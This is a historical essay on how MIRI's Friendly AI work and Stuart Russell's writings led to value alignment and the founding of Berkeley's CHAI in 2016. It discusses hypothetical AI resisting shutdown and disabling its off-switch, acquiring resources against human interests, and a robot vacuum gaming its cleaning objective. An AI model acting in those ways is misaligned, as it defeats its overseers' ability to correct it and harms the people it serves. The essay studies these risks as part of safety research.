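# The founding of the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the academic reframing of value alignment

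## AI risk and academic AI research before 2014

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a research center at the University of California, Berkeley, that studies how to build artificial intelligence (AI) whose objectives match what people want. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, opened it in August 2016. The worry behind it, that a very capable AI system might pursue the wrong goal, was at least fifteen years older, but until then its main advocates had been a small nonprofit and a few philosophers. How far the center, its funding and Russell's advocacy turned that worry into a subject of academic computer science depends on what the nonprofit and the academics each had before they met.

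### Friendly AI, 2000 to 2013

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the nonprofit in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. Singularity University had bought the institute's annual conference the month before, and MIRI (2013) explained that both organizations wanted people to stop confusing them.

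For its first four years, MIRI was just Yudkowsky. He had begun by assuming that an intelligence greater than ours would also be morally better. He came to think this was wrong, and turned to the problem of designing a superhuman AI whose goals are, and remain, good for people. He called such a system Friendly AI. In its strategy for 2013, MIRI shortened the definition to "a stably self-improving AI with humane values" (MIRI, 2013).

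"Humane values" and "stably" led to different kinds of work. On values, Yudkowsky wrote *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) and then *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which proposed that the system act on what people would wish for if they knew more, thought better and were more the people they wished they were. MIRI classed this as a philosophy problem, still too confusing for anyone to state precisely. Stability looked more tractable because researchers could state at least part of it mathematically.

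MIRI published little Friendly AI research in its first decade. From 2006 it put most of its effort into outreach, mainly the Singularity Summit conference and Yudkowsky's long series of essays, the Sequences. MIRI's *2013 in Review*, a self-assessment by Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, listed the public Friendly AI research of 2000 to 2012 as a few non-technical works, some philosophical writing on decision theory and three "somewhat technical" papers. Muehlhauser added that Yudkowsky had done much more in private, which outsiders could not check.

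The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) told supporters that outreach had succeeded well enough for the institute to "pivot to research," and the 2013 strategy narrowed the focus to the mathematics of Friendly AI. In an October 2013 conversation that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy later published, a participant from MIRI said that technical progress had to start because no one else would make it. Academic reception was another reason. MIRI wrote that forecasts and strategy papers about AI risk often failed to get "traction" in universities because they were interdisciplinary and speculative and relied on assumptions that other researchers did not share. A well-defined mathematical problem avoided this difficulty, since a mathematician could enjoy it without believing that it mattered. As an example, MIRI cited a draft result on its blog that drew a comment from Timothy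 Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, within hours.

In 2013, three years before CHAI existed, MIRI was already trying to get academics interested. But it approached mathematicians and logicians, with a problem that few AI researchers would have recognized as part of their field.

### Goal stability and the Löbian obstacle

That problem was goal stability, the property that an AI keeps its original goals when it rewrites itself or builds a successor. It matters most if one expects an "intelligence explosion," in which computers repeatedly design computers more intelligent than themselves. Giving the first AI good goals would then do little good if those goals changed in later versions.

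Yudkowsky asked for a proof, rather than the testing engineers normally rely on, because errors accumulate over successive rewrites. Suppose that each rewrite carries an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of corrupting the goals. That would be an excellent record for most software, yet after a thousand rewrites the chance that the goals are intact is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. Testing on sample problems leaves this kind of residual risk at every step, whereas with a proof, if the axioms are true, the thousandth rewrite is as safe as the first. Yudkowsky argued that rewrites happen, at least early on, inside a computer chip, which is deterministic enough for something like mathematical proof to apply, and said he was not seeking a feeling of absolute safety.

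In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) set out to model an agent that approves successors much like itself, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The obvious way to build such an agent fails.

A formal system $T$ is a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference, here strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. The formula $\Box\varphi$ means "there is a proof of $\varphi$ in $T$." $T$ can express this statement about itself because proofs can be coded as numbers. An agent has a single rule, which is to take an action only after finding a proof in $T$ that the action achieves the goal $G$. The agent considers switching on a successor with the same rule, $T$ and $G$.

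The agent cannot predict what the successor will do. If it could, there would be little point in building something more intelligent. What it does know is the successor's rule: whichever action $b$ the successor takes, the successor will first have found a proof that $b$ leads to $G$. In symbols, the agent knows

$$\Box(b \rightarrow G).$$

What it needs, before its own rule allows it to press the switch, is the plain statement $b \rightarrow G$. To get from one to the other it has to establish, inside $T$, that whatever $T$ proves is true:

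$$\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi \quad \text{for every statement } \varphi.$$

Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, rules out this seemingly harmless principle. According to the theorem, if $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$ for some $\varphi$, then $T$ also proves $\varphi$. If $T$ could prove $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$ for every $\varphi$, it could do so for a falsehood such as $0 = 1$, and by Löb's theorem it would then prove that $0 = 1$. A consistent system therefore cannot prove that everything it proves is true, so the agent cannot approve the successor on that ground, even though the successor reasons exactly as the agent does.

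Considering one action at a time does not help either. By the same theorem, $T$ proves "if the successor proves that $b$ works, then $b$ works" only when $T$ already proves that $b$ works. The agent would have to check each of the successor's decisions in advance, which defeats the purpose of delegating. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

An agent can get around this obstacle if it uses a stronger system, $T$ plus an axiom saying that $T$'s proofs are sound, because it can then approve a successor that uses plain $T$. But that successor can approve only a system weaker than its own, so each generation uses a weaker system, and after finitely many steps no further successor can be approved. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described technical ways to avoid this limit, including an "infinite waterfall" of systems in which each one can prove the next one sound, but they did not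 claim to have settled the matter. An agent that instead trusts its future selves without any proof faces the procrastination paradox, in which it can put a task off forever because it always trusts that a later self will do it.

The larger gap concerned agents that reason with probabilities, as real agents do. Logic is monotonic, which means that a valid proof stays valid whatever facts are added later, but a probability estimate can rise or fall as facts are added. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff left open the basic criterion by which an agent working with such estimates should approve a successor. A later technical report, announced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), returned to the question of how an agent can reason reliably about future versions more intelligent than itself.

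Yudkowsky conceded that the content was "very far off from how a realistic AI would work," but defended it with an analogy from chess. He argued that knowing how to play perfect chess with infinite computing power is not enough to build a working chess computer, but that a person who could not describe even that would be confused about the game. A commenter under his announcement replied that there might be ten billion equally plausible models of a self-improving AI, asked why work on this one should turn out to matter, and suggested waiting until it was clearer what advanced AI would look like. Yudkowsky answered that a first formalization, even a wrong one, lets people say exactly what it cannot do. That is a fair defense of doing the mathematics, but it doesn't really answer the commenter's question about how likely this mathematics was to apply to the machines people would actually build.

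### Objectives in academic AI

University researchers also had a theory of goals, which was older and more practical. In textbooks, an *agent* is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, and its *objective* is the quantity used to score its behavior. For example, a woman driving to work is an agent, and her objective might be to arrive in as few minutes as possible.

*Reinforcement learning* is the study of how an agent can learn to do well by trial and error when it receives a number, the reward, after each step. The driver tries one road on Monday and another on Tuesday, notes the minutes lost, and gradually settles on a policy, a rule for which way to turn at each junction. Formally, the agent moves through states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$, and the value of a policy $\pi$ is the reward it can expect to collect, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between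 0 and 1:

$$V^{\pi}(s_0) = E\left[R(s_0) + \gamma R(s_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2) + \dots\right].$$

Learning means finding the policy that maximizes this quantity. The designer supplies the reward function $R$, and the mathematics includes no check on whether it is the right one.

In a short 1998 conference paper, Russell proposed reversing the problem by inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from how it behaves. This is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. For example, a passenger who rides with a driver for a month might notice that she takes the longer road by the river on dry days and the highway in the rain. She is evidently not just minimizing travel time, and the passenger can begin to guess what else she cares about.

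Andrew Ng and Russell worked out algorithms for this in 2000. Their starting point is a test that any candidate reward function has to pass. If the observed policy $\pi$ really is the best one for $R$, then in every state $s$ the observed action must lead to successor states at least as valuable, on average, as those that any other action $a$ would lead to:

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, V^{\pi}(s') \;\geq\; \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V^{\pi}(s').$$

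Here $P$ gives the probability of landing in state $s'$. Far too many reward functions pass this test. A reward of zero everywhere passes for any behavior, since a driver who does not care where she goes would find every route equally good. Among the reward functions that pass, Ng and Russell preferred those under which deviating from the observed behavior would reduce the reward most, with a penalty on large rewards to keep the answer simple. That is a sensible convention, but the passenger cannot use it to determine whether the driver likes the river or dislikes trucks.

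They had two uses in mind. Biologists who model a foraging bee usually assume they know what it is maximizing, but how it weighs nectar against, say, flight distance or the risk of predators is something to find out. An engineer who wants a machine to drive well may find it easier to demonstrate good driving than to write down a formula for it. Neither use involved superhuman AI. The later idea of the assistance game, in which a machine shares a person's payoff without knowing what it is, grew out of this work.

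Inverse reinforcement learning and MIRI's work on the Löbian obstacle addressed complementary problems. In the tiling papers, the goal, $G$, has already been chosen correctly, and the problem is how to preserve it when agents rewrite themselves. Inverse reinforcement learning is about where $G$ might come from, and its agents never rewrite themselves. The closest MIRI came to connecting the two was a 2011 paper on value learning by Daniel Dewey, one of its research associates, which described an agent uncertain which of many possible utility functions it ought to serve.

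### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

Academic AI researchers considered the long-term risk as a profession once before 2014. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel on long-term AI futures and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell. The AAAI asked the panel to consider, among other things, machines that reach or surpass human intelligence. The AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including the chairs. Nearly all were well-known AI researchers, among them Ng. Russell is not on the list, nor is Yudkowsky or anyone else from MIRI.

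After months of email and telephone discussion, most of the panel met on February 21 and 22, 2009, at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the hazards of recombinant DNA. The chairs liked the symbolism but warned against taking it far. The biologists had met urgently after a moratorium on their own research, whereas AI researchers openly called their field's progress somewhat disappointing.

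In August 2009, Horvitz and Selman published an interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. It records "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion," about a coming "singularity," and about any large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The subgroup responsible for this topic also recommended telling people how unlikely such outcomes were and returning attention to shorter-term challenges. The panel did support research into verifying how complex systems behave, so as to "minimize unexpected outcomes," and some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that researchers could study its likelihood properly. Other subgroups took up privacy, the handover of control between machine and human, AI-assisted malware and legal liability.

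The report is limited evidence of the panelists' views. It was interim, it records no vote and names no dissenters, and "overall" could cover a good deal of disagreement. Horvitz and Selman also say little about why the panelists were skeptical, beyond remarks on the pace of the field. It seems more telling that they discuss loss of control in terms of science fiction, futurists and Asimov's laws of robotics, but never address MIRI's concern that a machine could do exactly what its objective specifies and the objective could be wrong.

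In a set of slides titled *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and that panelists had found them too alarmist. Five years on, he saw a change of sentiment among "a good fraction" of AI researchers, which he attributed mainly to machine perception finally starting to work. This is one insider's impression, not a survey. By his account, the change began around 2014, before CHAI opened, and its main cause was unrelated to advocacy.

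### How little the two sides met

MIRI's publication habits did not help it reach academics. MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014) lists that year's writing on strategy and explanation by venue: four papers that MIRI published itself, four aimed at journals (two of them still under consideration), four chapters in a peer-reviewed book, 23 blog posts and 16 interviews. Eight of the 51 items went to ordinary academic channels, in a year when MIRI was trying harder than before to reach academics. MIRI acknowledged the pattern in its 2013 strategy, saying that its explanatory papers had been useful because thousands of people found them on its website, "not because many people encounter our work in academic journals or books."

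MIRI's five workshops in 2013 drew 35 researchers, of whom MIRI counted three who held a faculty post of assistant professor or above. Fifteen had doctorates, nine in mathematics and four in computer science. At the end of that year, thirteen years after its founding, MIRI had one full-time researcher. The top researchers whom Muehlhauser hoped to recruit as collaborators most often complained that the work was not formal enough, or not clear enough to be worth the effort of decoding. "Experienced professors are not yet knocking down our door," he wrote in early 2014, though many graduate students were. Open Philanthropy, which reviewed MIRI's research in 2016 and paid for CHAI's launch the same year, described MIRI as "not a part of mainstream academia."

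Yet the research topics overlapped more than the researchers did. Muehlhauser found earlier academic work related to every open problem Yudkowsky had described. On keeping a system from acting with full autonomy before people have reason to trust it, he cited 2002 research on "adjustable autonomy" by a group including Milind Tambe, who had sat on the AAAI panel. He cited Jürgen Schmidhuber on stable self-improvement, but his list did not include inverse reinforcement learning. Muehlhauser concluded that researchers could frame Friendly AI "in ways palatable to academia."

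The Springer volume *Singularity Hypotheses* included both MIRI's case for an intelligence explosion and the profession's doubts about one. Alongside MIRI's four chapters, it contained *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012), which reprinted the panel's findings. (The book's copyright page has 2012, but MIRI dates it to 2013.)

In 2014, with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* due that summer, MIRI planned to keep cutting its public outreach for the rest of the year. It would leave most of that work to institutes at Oxford, Cambridge and MIT, and to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley (MIRI 2014).

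## How Russell restated the problem in his writings, 2009 to 2016

By 2014, when MIRI decided to leave part of its outreach to Russell, he had been asking in print for almost twenty years what would happen if AI succeeded. The first edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, his 1995 textbook with Peter Norvig, closed with a section titled "What If We Do Succeed?" Russell recalled in *Human Compatible* (2019) that the section pointed to possible good and bad outcomes but reached no firm conclusions. The third edition, published in 2009, went further.

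### The textbook's third edition

In section 26.3 of their 27-chapter book, Russell and Norvig covered six risks of AI. They gave the first five, including unemployment and a loss of accountability, a paragraph or two each. They gave the sixth, that the success of AI might end the human race, three and a half pages. MIRI reproduced parts of those pages in *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013).

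Russell and Norvig saw three ways an AI system could be more dangerous than ordinary software. It could misread the state of the world, as when a missile defense system detects an attack that isn't happening. Its designers could give it the wrong utility function, the quantity it tries to maximize. A system told to minimize human suffering, for example, would do best to kill everyone, because people would suffer even in paradise. Or its learning could lead it to behave in unintended ways. Russell and Norvig called this last risk "the most serious" and unique to AI, and they introduced it with I. J. Good's 1965 description of an intelligence explosion.

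Russell and Norvig then discussed a 2008 chapter in which Yudkowsky argued that designers should build friendliness in from the start, while expecting their designs to have flaws and the robot to keep changing. They wrote that a fixed utility function would not work, because a very powerful AI built in 1800 with the morals of the day would now be fighting to bring back slavery. But an AI that can revise its utility function might notice how people treat insects and decide to treat people the same way. They also cited the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who had suggested that even a chess program could endanger society. They concluded that a program needs safeguards once it can "learn and alter itself."

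In their account of Yudkowsky's work, Russell and Norvig described the challenge as "mechanism design," the economists' term for writing rules under which parties with their own interests produce a good result, and referred to "checks and balances." A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook* concluded that they had either misunderstood Yudkowsky or disagreed with him without saying so. Another replied that nobody should expect an introductory textbook to get every term exactly right. The first commenter seems to have a point, because Yudkowsky's work on goal stability concerns a single agent and its successors, with no balance of powers among them.

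MIRI still welcomed the "mainstream academic exposure." It reported that 1,200 universities used the textbook, though that figure doesn't show how many courses covered chapter 26, where the paragraph on the idea appears. Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence* explained the idea by quoting that paragraph.

### The newspaper article of May 2014

In 2009, Russell and Norvig ranked a self-changing AI above an AI with the wrong goal as a risk. Russell reversed that order over the next five years. He later wrote in *Human Compatible* that the people worrying about superhuman AI at the time of the third edition were mostly outsiders, and that he became convinced in 2013 that the issue belonged in the mainstream. This is a recollection from six years later, but it fits what he was doing at the time. In 2013 he organized a panel on the impacts of AI at IJCAI, one of the field's main conferences.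 That November he tried out his ideas on a mostly retired audience at an art gallery in London, asking them to imagine that aliens had announced they would arrive in thirty to fifty years.

On 1 May 2014, Hawking, Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek published *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, an article about the film *Transcendence*, in The Independent. They again compared the arrival of AI to that of aliens, and wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. Like MIRI, they based the warning on the possibility of an intelligence explosion. In the long term, they wrote, the impact of AI depends on "whether it can be controlled at all." They did not explain why control would be hard or mention wrong objectives.

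They also complained that little serious research was under way outside four nonprofit institutes, including MIRI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on CSER's advisory board (University of Cambridge, 2014). A short article with four authors is weak evidence of what Russell himself thought most important, but it suggests that in the spring of 2014 he was still willing to put his name to the self-improvement version of the argument.

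### "Of Myths and Moonshine"

In 2014 Russell made his case again on the website Edge, whose editor had invited comments of up to 500 words on an essay by Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and musician. *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014) attacked the whole discussion of superhuman machines. Lanier thought such talk added "a layer of religious thinking" to a technical field and misplaced the danger. If small killer drones spread, he argued, the drones are the problem, and it hardly matters whether teenagers or an algorithm sent them. Russell's comment was titled "Of Myths and Moonshine."

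In 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine." Within a day, Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014) quoted the lesson Russell drew from this, that the case for concern needs no proof, only a convincing argument for "a more-than-infinitesimal possibility."

His own argument required only that the machine be good at making decisions, not that it be conscious or malicious. A good decision here is one that scores well on a utility function written by people, but that function may not match human values, which are very hard to pin down. A sufficiently capable system will also prefer to stay in existence and acquire resources, whatever its task, because both help it succeed. Russell argued that even a small mismatch could be harmful. If a system optimizes over $n$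 variables but its objective depends on only $k$ of them, it will often push the rest to extreme values, and people who care about one of those may hate the result.

To see why, suppose that a controller divides 100 units of water a day among factories ($x_1$), farms ($x_2$) and the river below a dam ($x_3$), so that $n = 3$ and

$$x_1 + x_2 + x_3 = 100.$$

The designers score it on what the factories and farms produce. The objective therefore depends on $k = 2$ of the variables:

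$$R = 4\sqrt{x_1} + 3\sqrt{x_2}.$$

The square roots mean that each extra unit of water helps less than the one before. The highest possible score is 50, with $x_1 = 64$, $x_2 = 36$ and $x_3 = 0$, which leaves the river dry even though nobody asked for that.

Now suppose that people do care about the river, and that a full account of what they want would be

$$V = 4\sqrt{x_1} + 3\sqrt{x_2} + 5\sqrt{x_3}.$$

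With old pumps that can divert only 64 units a day, the controller's best choice is to send about 41 units to the factories and 23 to the farms, leaving 36 in the river. Its score is $R = 40$, and the value to people is $V = 40 + 30 = 70$, close to the best possible value of 70.7. New pumps remove the limit, and the score rises to 50 while the value to people falls to 50. Taking the last unit from the river adds only about 0.25 to the score and reduces the river's value to people by 5, but the controller takes it because its objective doesn't include that loss.

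The river runs dry because the factories and farms need its water. The controller would have no reason to change something that does not affect its score, such as the color of the pump house. So "often" in Russell's claim depends on how many of the things people value need the same resources as the machine's task. His point about acquiring resources matters because a system that gathers more of them will compete with more of what people value.

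There are two obvious replies. The first, which Lanier would make, is to limit the equipment. This works in the example because the old pumps protected the river. One answer in Russell's comment is that a highly capable system might have access through the internet to "billions of screens and most of our infrastructure," so no single pump could serve as the limit. The second reply is to add the river to the objective once someone notices the problem, as engineers routinely do when correcting specifications. This fails if the first mistake is irreversible, and Russell thought a capable enough system could make such a mistake. The real disagreement is over how capable the system would have to be, which he did not try to settle in his 500-word comment.

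Russell's proposed remedy was for researchers to change the goal of their field from pure intelligence to intelligence "provably aligned with human values." He did not want regulation of basic research. He wanted AI researchers to treat alignment as part of their own subject, as fusion researchers treat containment. He added that they would need alignment anyway for fairly unintelligent machines that work among people.

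MIRI had replied to the same discussion before Russell did. In *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"*, it answered the psychologist Steven Pinker, who had objected that stories of AI disaster give machines the psychology of an alpha male. MIRI agreed with Pinker that goals are separate from intelligence, but said that despotic machines were not its concern. It argued that a system whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi would still do best to turn all available resources into computers and remove anyone who might interfere. MIRI called aims that are useful for almost any final goal "convergent instrumental goals", and gave the examples of acquiring resources, self-improvement and protecting one's goals from change. Russell's examples were resources and survival, which left out self-improvement and goal protection, on which MIRI's mathematical work depended.

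MIRI added a note that Russell's comment "echoes some of the points" in its own reply. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford, went further and introduced the comment as a description of its own position. These responses don't show that Russell had changed anyone's mind, because MIRI, FHI and CSER, which all publicized the comment, were already worried before he wrote it. Wikipedia's article *AI alignment* still quotes the sentence about $n$ and $k$ to explain harmful side effects. Being widely quoted doesn't show that the comment persuaded its readers, though. Finding that out requires asking them, as surveys of AI researchers later did with this argument.

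### Household robots and a research agenda

Russell returned to Edge in 2015 with a short answer on how machines might get the right values. "Being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions," he wrote, because a machine can maximize its utility function well and still decide badly if the function is wrong. He blamed the practice, common to AI, economics, statistics and operations research, of taking the utility function as given, which he later called the standard model. If the outcome is terrible, researchers say that the function was wrong and the system did its job. Russell pointed out that nobody would accept this excuse if he behaved the same way.

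Russell suggested that machines learn human values from human behavior through inverse reinforcement learning, the method he had proposed in 1998. A household robot that watches its owner make coffee in the morning learns that coffee is desirable in some circumstances, while a robot with an English owner learns that tea is desirable in all circumstances. The robot learns how to help the people around it get what they value, without coming to want coffee or tea for itself.

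Russell admitted that people are inconsistent, irrational and weak-willed, but he gave five reasons for optimism:

- People have left an enormous record of what they do and of how they feel about what others do.
- Machines can share what they learn about values that people have in common.
- Companies that sell robots and self-driving cars have a financial reason to solve the problem.
- Learning values does not seem harder than learning how the rest of the world works.
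- A cautious machine that starts out very unsure of what people want would ask them, and study their history and literature, before doing anything serious.

The first reason is weaker than it looks because many different reward functions fit the same behavior, as Ng and Russell had shown in 2000, and a longer record of behavior is not by itself enough to tell them apart. Attitudes may help, which is perhaps why Russell called them crucial. The fourth reason is an impression that he did not argue for. The fifth was the most useful to researchers because it described a machine they could try to build.

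Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, set such ideas within a much wider agenda. The article came out in *AI Magazine*, the magazine of the AAAI, and a draft was the basis for an open letter in January 2015. Much of it concerns jobs, law, privacy and weapons. For computer scientists, the authors divided the problem into four kinds of research:

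- Verification is proving that a system meets its formal requirements ("Did I build the system right?").
- Validity is making sure that a system that meets its requirements has no unwanted effects ("Did I build the right system?").
- Security is preventing deliberate manipulation by outsiders.
- Control is keeping people able to correct a system after it starts to run ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?").

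A verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies $\phi$, then the behavior satisfies $\psi$." The proof can be sound and the machine still useless, because $\psi$ may be the wrong requirement. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" gives an example from Russell and Norvig's textbook, in which a robot vacuum cleaner has the task of cleaning up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own container. It repeatedly dumps the dirt and cleans it up again, which satisfies $\psi$, but $\psi$ should have been about the cleanliness of the floor. Proof alone cannot catch this kind of mistake, the paper says, because "beneficial" and "desirable" have no separate formal definition against which to check $\psi$. That is a difficulty for MIRI's hope of proving that a system's goals survive when it rewrites itself, since the proof would preserve a bad goal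 too. It is also a difficulty for Russell's phrase "provably aligned with human values," because one can prove things about a model of human values, but whether the model is right is an empirical question.

The second half of the agenda applies the same four headings to AI that might surpass people at most tasks. Russell and his colleagues justified this by comparing it to home insurance, which is worth buying even though a fire is unlikely. Under validity, they wrote that spelling out our preferences might be impractical, which would make "aligning" the values of powerful systems with our own difficult, and that inverse reinforcement learning "may offer a viable approach." Under control, they discussed systems that do not resist being switched off. Verification covers many topics, including AI that rewrites itself and the obstacle from mathematical logic that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had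 described. They discussed the intelligence explosion last and quoted the AAAI panel's doubts about it.

They also cited at least six of MIRI's self-published technical reports, and thanked Luke Muehlhauser along with Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, the chairs of that panel. This is better evidence of contact between MIRI and academic AI than anything from before 2014. But Dewey had been a research associate at MIRI, so the citations do not show that researchers without such ties had begun reading its reports.

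In 2016 Russell gave a talk in a series MIRI hosted. His slides, *AI: The Story So Far*, quote the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that we had better be sure a machine's purpose is the one we really desire. Russell traced the idea back to King Midas. He also listed the usual reasons for ignoring the problem and replied to each. One was that we could simply not give a machine a drive for self-preservation, and he answered that it is "hard to fetch the coffee after you're dead."

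In his 2014 comment, Russell had treated self-preservation as part of the danger, and in the talk he proposed a way to remove it. A robot with a fixed objective has an incentive to disable its off-switch. Russell would instead give the robot the aim of realizing human values, which it would start out uncertain about and learn from what people do. Since a person would switch it off only when that led to a better outcome for people, the robot would have a reason to allow it. This assumes that the person decides sensibly, but a later slide describes humans as "nasty, irrational, inconsistent." None of the slides covered AI that rewrites itself, even though this was MIRI's own event.

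### Russell's version beside MIRI's

| | MIRI, 2013–2014 | Russell, late 2014–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Main danger | Almost any goal, pursued by a superhuman system, is fatal to people | The objective leaves out things that people value |
| Instrumental goals | Resources, self-improvement, protection of goals | Resources, survival |
| AI that rewrites itself | Central to the mathematical work | One topic in a long agenda, absent from the Edge comment |
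| Source of good goals | An open problem, with early work on value learning | Inverse reinforcement learning from human behavior |
| Typical example | A system that calculates digits of pi | A household robot that learns about coffee |

Russell kept the core of MIRI's argument, that a machine can ruin things by doing exactly what its objective specifies. He also proposed that machines learn values, an idea that Dewey had written about in 2011 and that MIRI had covered in a 2014 report, *The Value Learning Problem*, which Russell and colleagues cited. Russell added an established method from his own field and applied the argument to machines that other researchers were already trying to build. A student could then work on a robot that misreads its owner without taking a view on the intelligence explosion, the part of the argument that the AAAI panel had doubted.

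After the change, Russell's own proposals did not address the risk that an AI system could learn the right values and then lose them when it rewrote itself. Russell and his co-authors acknowledged this problem in their agenda, but his writings do not explain why he came to give it less attention. He may have thought it less urgent, or he may have expected colleagues to stop listening if he emphasized it.

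### Where "value alignment" came from

It is unclear who first used "alignment," the term that replaced "Friendly AI." Russell wrote of "the value alignment problem" in an Edge comment in November 2014, and the LessWrong post *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* treats that comment as the source. In this account, Rob Bensinger of MIRI picked up the term from Russell, Yudkowsky adopted it in 2015, and the researcher Paul Christiano was using it by 2016.

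MIRI's account differs slightly. In the LessWrong thread *When was the term AI alignment coined*, the earliest use by Russell that one commenter could find was also from 2014. In a fuller copy of the thread, a commenter writing on MIRI's behalf recalled that Russell suggested the word to MIRI that year, before anyone used it publicly. The same commenter reported that drafts of MIRI's research agenda used "Friendly AI" on 23 October and "aligned AI" by 20 November. Lanier's essay went up on 14 November, so MIRI would have had at most six days to take the word from Russell's published comment, and a private suggestion fits these dates better.

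Russell may not have been first either. According to two commenters' recollections on a forum, one of them secondhand, MIRI's drafts had already contained the phrase "reliably aligned with the intentions of its programmers," and Russell denied coining the name when one of the commenters asked him at an event. *Interpersonal and socio-cultural alignment*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, found no source for the word in a 2016 talk by Yudkowsky, and its author guessed that he had taken it from ordinary intellectual English. That seems plausible for the others too, since "aligned" was already an ordinary word. Within a few weeks in late 2014, both Russell and MIRI were using it to name the problem.

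They used it somewhat differently. MIRI dropped "value" and settled on "AI alignment" because, its commenter explained, people might otherwise think that learning human values was the whole problem. The commenter also thought "value alignment" could suggest that humans and machines each have values that they must reconcile. The shorter term spread further and, according to *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, took off in 2018 with Rohin Shah's newsletter and the opening of the Alignment Forum, a website for research on the subject. Wikipedia's editors adopted it in April 2020, and Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* followed in October. Most of these early users were already working on the problem, so the term's spread is poor evidence that researchers outside their circle had come to share the worry.

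## The founding of the center and what the grant records show

By mid-2016 Russell had a name for the problem, a method for working on it and a published research agenda, but no institution. UC Berkeley announced the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) on 29 August 2016. Jeffrey Norris wrote the announcement for Berkeley News, according to CHAI's *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

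### The people and the plan

Russell brought in seven co-investigators. Three were colleagues at Berkeley: Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, computer scientists who work on robotics, and Tom Griffiths, a professor of psychology and cognitive science. Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern joined from Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja from the University of Michigan. All seven were already professors, whereas only three faculty members had come to MIRI's five workshops in 2013. Selman had co-chaired the AAAI panel that in 2009 reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion. A co-investigator may give a center very little time, though, so their joining is little evidence of how far any of them meant to change their own research.

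In the announcement, Russell dismissed the evil robots of science fiction and gave a household example. A robot told to clean the bath might use mother's white dress, as the Cat in the Hat did, because it doesn't understand that a clean dress is worth more than a clean bath. He said that AI systems must stay under human control even if they become more capable than humans, and that this would take "cast-iron formal proofs, not just good intentions."

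That sounds like Yudkowsky, who had also wanted proof where engineers normally rely on testing. But proof does not appear among the topics that Open Philanthropy, which paid for the launch, expected the center to study:

- Value alignment through inverse reinforcement learning and similar methods, with text and video as sources of evidence about what people want.
- Value functions that depend on things a machine can observe only in part and people define only in part, such as "health" and "death." A hospital robot can read a patient's pulse, but it has no instrument for health.
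- The structure of human value systems, given that people have limited powers of calculation and contradict themselves.
- Conceptual questions, such as what an ideal value system would look like, how to trade one person's interests against another's, and whether values stay stable over the long term.

All four are about finding out what people value and describing it in a form a machine can use. Any proof would depend on that description, and Russell admitted in the same announcement that people vary greatly in their values and often fail to live up to them. The research plan therefore fell well short of supporting the promise of cast-iron proof.

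MIRI helped set up the center. Andrew Critch, a mathematician on its research staff, took leave to help launch both CHAI and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that provides services to university research groups. In March 2018 he became CHAI's first research scientist and continued to advise MIRI's team, according to MIRI's *March 2018 Newsletter* (2018). MIRI (2016) had also told its readers about the grant and described CHAI as "an academic AI safety research institute." MIRI evidently didn't treat the center as a rival. Critch's move is good evidence that the two organizations were close, though it doesn't show whether he brought any of MIRI's ideas to CHAI.

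### Why Open Philanthropy paid for it

Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* reported that this was its biggest grant on AI risk at the time. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

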